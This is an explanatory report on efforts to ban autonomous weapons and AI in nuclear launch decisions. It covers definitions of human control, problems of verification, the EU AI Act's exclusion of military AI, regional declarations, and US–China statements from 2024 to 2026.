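# International bans on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear launch decisions: precedents, verification and enforcement

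## What the proposed bans cover and what verification means

The proposed international bans on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear launch decisions both aim to leave decisions about killing to humans. The first would cover weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, and the second would cover the decision to fire nuclear weapons. As of December 2026, no treaty contains either ban. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of a launch, but none of these promises provides for inspectors.

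Older arms treaties mostly covered objects that inspectors could find and count, such as missiles or chemical stockpiles. An autonomous weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software, which makes a ban hard to define as well as to verify.

### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents often call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.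 The person who launched it cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

A weapon can meet the definition without AI, as a landmine does when its sensor responds to a footstep. Software that only steers a weapon, or keeps it locked on a target a person has already picked, does not make the weapon autonomous.

A remotely operated weapon has no crew aboard either, but a human operator chooses its targets over a communications link.

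The same drone can attack with or without an operator in charge. The Mini Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into its target with a warhead. It weighs 50 kg, carries a 7 kg warhead, stays in the air for at least 80 minutes and has a range of 100 km. It has a camera for visible and infrared light, and a seeker that homes in on radar emissions. IAI offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". With an operator in charge, a person chooses the target from the camera image and can still call off the dive. In the autonomous mode, the drone searches for and attacks whatever fits its target profile. The fragments left at the target would be the same in both cases, so they wouldn't show which mode was used.

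### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target, and "on the loop" when the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "on the loop" to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since its definition includes weapons with an override if they can attack without further input (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

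"In the loop" is a looser standard than it sounds. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt them down one at a time, it is hard to say who selected the targets. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann had already asked whether the operator must put a cursor on each target or may simply say "Go" when only one group is in view.

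Human control is the general term for the requirement that a responsible person makes the decision to use force. States disagree on how much information, time and power to intervene that person needs. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has said the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Gubrud and Altmann want a much stricter standard, under which a commander would have to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition, and hold fire if that proved impossible. This would be hard when software has already drawn boxes around likely targets on the commander's screen.

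The Phalanx is a radar-guided cannon that defends warships against incoming missiles. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that it entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to the U.S. Navy, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that it has a manual override, so a human is on the loop. By most definitions it is an autonomous weapon, and a ban that covered it would take away a defence that navies have used for more than four decades against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each burst. The current version can also fire at helicopters and small boats, so the obvious reason for exempting it, that it shoots at missiles and not at people, does not quite hold.

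Much of the discussion of a "ban on autonomous weapons" concerns banning some of them and restricting others. Gubrud and Altmann propose a general ban with a narrow exception for supervised systems that protect a place or vehicle with people in it, and only where human reactions are too slow. The ICRC would prohibit only autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and those aimed at people. It would limit what the rest may target, how long and over what area they may operate, and under whose supervision. In August 2026 it urged states to let the permitted weapons target only "military objectives by nature", such as warships and military radars.

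The newest agreed wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons and is open to all parties. On 4 September 2026, after years of dispute over definitions, it settled on a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the word "capable" considerably broadens the scope. A Mini Harpy with the autonomous option can do all this on every flight, including those on which an operator picks the target. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what the weapon "is intended" to do.

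The two wordings can classify the same drone differently. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, as Just Security reports. The drone therefore looks autonomous if judged by its capability but semi-autonomous if judged by its intended use. An inspector can at least try to test a drone's capability, but has much less to examine when checking its intended use.

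### Two different nuclear bans

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. A ban on AI in this system could be narrow or wide.

The narrow version of the nuclear ban would only prohibit machines from deciding to launch. The wide version would also keep AI out of the earlier steps, where software analyzes satellite and radar data to assess whether missiles are on the way and sets out options for a leader. Such software is decision support, meaning it gives humans warnings, assessments or options but does not give the order.

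The use of AI in nuclear launch decisions needs a separate text, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover most of it. Sari separates decision support, which informs a choice, from weapons, which apply force, and the ICRC likewise leaves decision support out of its paper. A treaty that made this distinction would not cover a nuclear warning system, however heavily a leader relied on it. It might not even cover a machine that gave the launch order, if human planners had already set the missiles' targets, because the machine would choose only when to launch.

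The narrow ban requires little of a government that never intended to let a machine order a launch. Its weakness shows when a leader has only a few minutes to decide and warning software reports an attack with high confidence. If the report is wrong and the leader believes it, a launch caused mainly by a software error would still comply with the ban, because a human gave the order. This risk is the argument for the wide ban, which would also cover early warning. However, better software might also expose a false alarm that tired officers would have passed up the chain. Computers have processed early-warning data for decades, so a ban on "AI" in warning would also have to define which programs count.

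### Treaties, political commitments and domestic laws

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A party that breaks it violates a legal obligation to the other parties, which can demand that it stop. Examples include the 1997 landmine convention and much of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. That law also applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that it already prohibits those that nobody can reliably direct at a military target, but wants a new treaty to state this explicitly.

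A political commitment is a public promise that a state is not legally bound to keep. The presidents of the United States and China made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments are quick to make and need no ratification. A later government can also drop them without breaking any law, though doing so may damage its reputation.

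Domestic law binds people, companies and officials within one state, and courts can enforce it, but that state can usually repeal it alone. Internal policy is even easier to change. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and it explicitly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It waives this review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, which includes the Phalanx in its usual role. The directive constrains American officers but gives other countries no rights. In 2026, a White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

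*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) lists binding instruments, codes of conduct and political statements among the possible results of the international talks. The experts' task under the Geneva mandate was to produce elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), so states could work on the content without agreeing whether it would be binding.

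### Verification, compliance and enforcement

Suppose two neighbouring countries sign a treaty that bans them from using drones in autonomous mode. During a border clash, the first country's Mini Harpy destroys the second country's radar truck. The second country says that no human chose the truck.

Compliance is whether the first country kept the treaty. That depends on whether an operator picked that truck, even if no outsider ever finds out.

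Verification means gathering and judging evidence on this point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The second country might start with national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence). If its receivers picked up no radio link to the drone during the dive, that would be suggestive but not conclusive, since some drones can keep pursuing an operator's chosen target after the link fails. A live link would not be conclusive either, because the operator might only have been watching. The best evidence is in the first country's control station, and the treaty might not give anyone a right to see it.

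Enforcement is what other parties or institutions do once they find a breach. They might protest publicly, impose sanctions, suspend the treaty or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

A country may comply with a ban but be unable to prove it, or inspectors may prove a breach and nobody acts. States may also comply without any verification. Gubrud and Altmann observe that the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on blinding lasers lack any compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. It is doubtful how far this would hold for a weapon with much greater military value, and Gubrud and Altmann themselves call for a strong set of compliance measures.

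### Possession, development and use

A rule may forbid developing, possessing or using a weapon, and verifying each prohibition requires different evidence. Many treaties combine these prohibitions. The full title of the landmine convention, for example, lists use, stockpiling, production and transfer.

Inspectors would verify a ban on possession by examining the weapons a state holds. This would work well for a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles because, as Gubrud and Altmann note, most have no room for a crew and are easy to recognise. It would work badly for a ban that covered autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones. Converting a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and they judge it virtually impossible to prove that no autonomous option exists anywhere in the code. Such proof would also require opening the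 code to foreigners, which they expect states to refuse as far too intrusive.

Verification of a ban on development would focus on laboratories and test ranges. Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful about verifying this kind of ban, reasoning that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials under autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. That argument has weakened since 2013. If companies may lawfully build drones that recognise and track targets and leave only the last step to an operator, they can do most of the testing in the open, and a state would have little left to hide.

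Verifying a rule on use requires evidence of who chose the target in a particular attack, what that person could see, and when the command was sent. Physical remains reveal little of this. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggest the sealed-record scheme, in which states keep tamper-evident records of each attack for later checking. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and type of target are also mostly rules on use, so checking them would require mission data that only the attacker holds. A ban on machine launch orders can't be verified by waiting for evidence of use, because the first breach could be a nuclear war. Any useful check would have to happen earlier and cover the design and procedures of launch systems, which states guard more closely than almost anything else.

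Every commitment, from a summit statement to a treaty with its own inspectorate, raises the same four questions:

1. What does it forbid: possession, development, use, or some mixture?
2. Whom does it bind, and do they include the states that have the weapons?
3. Who can check, and what may they look at?
4. What follows a breach?

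## The EU AI Act's prohibited practices and other regional commitments

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in all 27 member states. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and violations are punishable by fines, which makes the Act the closest existing equivalent to an international ban on particular uses of AI. It does not cover weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament and regional groups in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have addressed autonomous weapons, but mostly in texts without legal force.

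### What Article 5 prohibits

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two prohibitions on sexual material. The law firm copy in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting list of ten prohibited practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, so that they make a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made
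- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way
- generating realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (added in 2026)
- generating child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows it, for instance in a criminal investigation (added in 2026)
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
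- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation
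- identifying people at a distance in public places in real time for law enforcement, outside three exceptions

Most of these rules forbid both supplying the system and using it. The rule on real-time identification forbids only the use, so a company may sell the software to the police. The Act also does not cover research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A weapons treaty on the same pattern would restrict transfer and use but let states develop and stockpile the weapons.

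In writing its new rules on sexual material, the EU had to decide whether to ban systems for what they can do or for what they are intended to do, a problem the Geneva negotiators also face. An ordinary image generator can produce illegal pictures even if its maker never intended it to, so a ban based on capability would cover most image generators. A ban based only on intent would let makers deny the intention. Under the EU's rules, a supplier breaks the law if the system is meant to produce the prohibited material. A supplier also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using the system to produce the material.

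Such a rule would prohibit a manufacturer from selling a remotely operated drone that customers could easily switch to autonomous attack. The manufacturer would have to lock the autonomous mode or leave it out. This is probably a better test than "capable" or "intended" alone. Someone would still have to examine the lock, and an army that controls its own software could remove the lock after delivery.

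### Why the Act leaves out military AI

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as any organisation, whether an army or a private contractor, supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

The legislators justified the Act's exclusion of military and defence AI in recital 24 of the text that the Council of the EU published in 2024, citing two parts of the Treaty on European Union. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no obligations. Under Article 4(2) of the treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Chapter 2 of Title V covers foreign and defence policy, including the common security and defence policy in Articles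 42 to 46. The treaty rules out ordinary legislation in this field and gives the EU's Court of Justice hardly any jurisdiction over it.

The AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a single-market law. Its 2026 amendment rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can circulate. A prohibition on autonomous weapons in the same law would have faced a legal challenge as well as political resistance. Recital 24 calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be compatible with that position, since it would itself be public international law.

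The national security part of the exclusion is legally weaker than the rest. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, argues that it conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future judgment could narrow it. According to Verfassungsblog, which published the analysis, the wording of Article 2(3) dates from the final stages of the negotiations. The Act excludes national security but covers public security, and the boundary between the two is hard to draw in practice.

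### The same software in three hands

Suppose a French company makes software that compares faces in live video with a list of wanted people.

The company first sells the software to a police force. The police may use it on a public street only to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious offences. France must already have passed a law that permits such use. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, then obtain permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and apply for permission within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person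 solely because the software found a match.

The company then sells the software to the army, which installs it on an armed drone that searches for people on a target list. None of these conditions applies to the army's use. The army needs no court order under the Act and has nothing to register. The Act requires more than a match before the police act against a suspect, but a drone that attacked on a match alone would not breach it. International humanitarian law would still apply, and such an attack might well violate it.

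If a company markets the same product to an army and a non-military customer, recital 24 of the EU AI Act brings the product within the Act, and the company must meet a supplier's obligations. This does not change the army's freedom to use the product.

Finally, the army lends its copy of the software to the police for a week before an international summit. Under recital 24, the Act covers the software as soon as someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The police must make sure that it complies, so they need the same permissions as before. Compliance could be difficult if the army bought a special version for which the company never prepared civilian documentation.

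The government could instead claim the exclusion again by calling the summit operation a matter of national security. Using soldiers for police work would not automatically bring the operation under the exclusion, because the Act defines a law enforcement authority to include any body that national law entrusts with public powers to prevent crime or threats to public security. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers missions abroad. ECNL (2022), a European civil liberties organisation, asked in a paper on the draft Act whether "military purposes" would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism, and the final Act does not define the term.

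### Who enforces the prohibitions

The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

National regulators handle most of the enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes responsibility as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country enforcing different prohibitions. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, it found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Their deterrent effect was therefore still largely untested, though companies may have quietly dropped some products.

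The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Since the 2026 amendment its officials can:

- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff
- order the company to give access to its AI systems and explain them
- call on national authorities, including the police, if the company obstructs an inspection
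- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates

If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office acted lawfully, and the Court can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

Regulators also have a right to documents. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the company if necessary. The Act permits but closely regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many biometric systems. Their suppliers must keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, and must hand them over when a regulator gives a reason for asking. The 2026 amendment postponed these suppliers'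 duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Similar logs from an autonomous weapon would be valuable evidence of who chose a target.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). Large companies face whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. The maximum for most other violations is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that broke the rule on real-time identification might not be fined.

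The AI Act's enforcement works because a company wants to sell in the EU, usually has offices or money there, and has to accept the judgment of the EU's courts. A state at war, by contrast, does not sell its weapons to its enemy, so an order to withdraw them from the market would not threaten it, and the two countries have probably cut most trade already. The AI Office's powers of entry apply only within the EU, and no official can enter a warring state's bases with a warrant and rely on local police to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police force to carry out its judgment.

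### Is the Act a precedent for a weapons ban?

There is a fairly strong case for treating the EU AI Act as a precedent for how to draft a ban on autonomous weapons. Twenty-seven states accepted binding prohibitions defined by what people do with software, and a weapons ban would need to be defined the same way. The rule on real-time identification allows a program in one situation and forbids it in another, and it requires an official decision and a notification for each use. The Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

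The EU can also add to the list of prohibitions. It added two less than two years after the Act entered into force, through a procedure in which no single government has a veto, unlike in the CCW, where every government has one.

EU legislators considered the use of lethal force and chose to leave it out of the AI Act. A government that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons can cite the Act as evidence that even states willing to regulate AI strictly want to exempt their armies.

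Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that the Act failed to ban real-time identification effectively and still allows broad use. The Act makes exceptions for terrorism and threats to life, and governments would raise the same security concerns in a weapons negotiation. A weapons ban would probably attract even wider exceptions.

The most serious difference is that a state risks more by complying with a weapons ban than with the AI Act. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a battle to an army that cheated, whereas French police who give up real-time face recognition do not become weaker against the German police. EU members can therefore tolerate slower and patchier enforcement of Article 5 than rival armies could tolerate for a weapons ban. This makes the Act a poor model for verifying a weapons ban, though its wording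 is still useful.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (European Parliament, 2024). The convention opened for signature that September, and the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. Unlike the AI Act, it is a treaty, and it binds countries outside Europe that ratify it.

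Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes matters of national defence completely. The exemption for national security is conditional. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Defence is treated differently because the Council's founding statute of 1949 places it outside the organisation's work. This made the convention unlikely to ban autonomous weapons, whatever the Council's members thought of them.

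The convention would offer little verification in any case. Parties report their actions to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

### The European Parliament's resolutions and a condition on EU money

The European Parliament has supported a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In a February 2014 resolution on armed drones, it called for a ban on developing, producing and using weapons that can carry out strikes without human intervention. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge the EU and its member states to work towards negotiations on a binding prohibition. It wanted humans to keep control over selecting and attacking targets. In a January 2021 resolution, it again called for human control over military AI.

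These resolutions show what a majority of the Parliament wanted, but they do not bind the member states or their armies. European governments decide their own positions in Geneva.

The Parliament did help pass one binding rule. Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, denies funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. It still allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The Commission can enforce the restriction by refusing a grant, which is much easier than inspecting an arsenal.

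The rule is narrow, however. A member state can pay for the same weapon from its national budget. The word "possibility" also leaves a gap. A drone like the Mini Harpy arguably complies because human control is possible, even if its users later switch it to autonomous mode.

### Belén, CARICOM and Freetown

Three regional conferences outside Europe called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

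| Declaration | Where and when | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | Costa Rica, February 2023 | More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states |
| CARICOM Declaration | Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023 | The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of 15 members |
| Freetown Communiqué | Sierra Leone, April 2024 | States of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc |

All three call for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument. The Belén text calls for both prohibitions and regulations, and stresses meaningful human control to keep people and states accountable. This is close to the ICRC's approach. The CARICOM declaration takes the same position on behalf of a smaller group. Several of its members had already joined the Belén text, so adding up the three lists of states would overstate the support.

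The declarations are political commitments that at most oblige their supporters to work for a treaty. They set up no inspections or penalties.

The regional declarations are mainly useful in diplomacy, because governments that agree on a position beforehand can push for it together at the United Nations. They put little direct pressure on the United States, China, Russia and Israel, which have some of the most advanced programmes but belong to none of the groups that issued the declarations.

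A regional declaration can lead to binding law. In 1963 the presidents of five Latin American countries declared that they wanted their region free of nuclear weapons. This led to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region and requires international safeguards on nuclear material. None of the five countries had nuclear weapons to give up. Inspectors could also measure uranium and plutonium, but they would have nothing comparable to measure under a regional ban on autonomous weapons.

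## The US–China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China belong to none of the regional groups that called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but their presidents have discussed human control. Their 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the American side, they also agreed that a human should be involved in every major military operation. Both are political commitments with no inspections. China also published the 2024 statement, but the American account appears to be the only source for the 2026 agreement.

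### Lima, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In its account of the meeting, the White House said the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that they wanted to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government made the same point about nuclear weapons in its own account.

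The two countries took a year to agree on a statement about human control. Shortly before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge to keep AI out of drones and nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed only to start government talks on AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Two months later, China suspended its separate talks with Washington on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

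The United States had already made a similar pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so China's agreement was the new development in Lima. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. He presented it as an example of rivals managing a shared risk.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts urged them to reaffirm the Lima statement, since Trump had never made the promise himself. It is unclear whether they did. If they did, they gave it little prominence afterwards. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of results from their next summit, mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran.

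That next summit took place in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it. They did agree on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents.

The two governments published almost the same text about this, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions side by side. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026".

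The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Within a day, the Chinese government published an English text that used "AI" throughout. Either Xi had not agreed to the new term, or his government didn't feel bound by the agreement.

### What the incident channel is for

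Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each country would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

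Officials' statements suggest that they mainly have runaway software in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel for the United States, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) gave AI agents that escape control as an example of the risks under discussion.

The most detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it listed three subjects for November:

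- a shared scale of AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a severe loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how fast, with what information, and what to do about a country that fails to report
- a larger role for other countries in the discussion

The proposal on failures to report is the closest any of these exchanges comes to enforcement, but it would apply only to reporting. None of the three subjects covers weapons or nuclear command and control.

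The two countries would probably discuss an attack by a malfunctioning drone over a military line rather than the AI channel. In September their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". A military line would be more useful than the AI channel in a confrontation at sea, because the officers on it would know where their own ships and drones were. However, Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement on the memorandum as light on details.

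Neither line would provide verification. If a Chinese drone hit an American destroyer and a Chinese officer called to say that the software had failed, the American officer could pass the message on but could not check whether it was true.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The two countries had already held the first exchange when their presidents agreed to set up the dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that trade negotiators discussed AI before the Washington summit. This is probably why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange.

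On 10 November Bessent said the coming presidential meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, but by early December they had announced no results that bear on weapons.

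### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him. The official Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026).

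| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military operations | Both presidents agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major one (Bessent) | No mention |
| Autonomous military action | Both agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Bessent) | No mention |
| Human control in general | Humans should "always be involved" in military decisions (Bessent) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) |
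| Safety rules | Both want "at least minimum guardrails", which they did not define (Trump) | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks (Xi) |

Trump made his remark about guardrails in an interview with NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Chinese account attributes the sentence about human control to Xi, as something the two countries should do. It records no reply from Trump and no agreement on AI. It records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". In arms control, this phrase usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. But Xi applied it to the whole relationship, so the phrase doesn't show that the plan will cover nuclear weapons.

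There are reasons to believe Bessent. He had announced before the trip that human judgment was on the agenda, and Xi had called for human control at both of the last two summits. If the Chinese government wants AI under human control, it has little reason to object to human involvement in major operations. It also isn't known to have denied his account.

However, Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and he was describing the agreement from memory in a television interview. The September dispute over "super intelligence" had already shown that an American account of what both leaders agreed may not match the Chinese text. Trump and Xi probably exchanged general remarks about keeping humans in charge, but it is much less certain that Xi accepted a rule about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither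 government had explained how the understanding would work.

On the same day, Trump also told the summit that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. This is consistent with what Bessent said, since a president can promise to keep a human in military decisions without regulating any company, but it makes a detailed agreement with inspectors seem unlikely.

Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). It is unclear whether the agreement on nuclear risks covers AI.

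### What the words leave open

The Lima statement refers to the need to "maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already have it. Neither country had to change anything to comply.

The Lima statement covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, as the narrow version of a nuclear ban would, so it leaves out decision support such as early-warning software. Only its promise to develop military AI prudently applies to such software, and a government is unlikely to admit that it broke that promise.

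It is also unclear when the human has to decide. A president could order in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. A human would have made the decision, perhaps years earlier, but nobody could reconsider it during the crisis. Most people would probably not call that human control, but a government that wanted such a system could argue that the system complied with the wording.

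One advantage of the Lima sentence is that it does not mention AI. It applies equally to a neural network and a simple automatic trigger, so the two governments can't avoid it by arguing about which programs count as AI.

**"Involved".** Bessent gave three quite different versions of the Shenzhen agreement in one interview. Suppose a commander sends 500 drones into a strait with orders to attack any warship they find over the next six hours, and the drones select their own targets.

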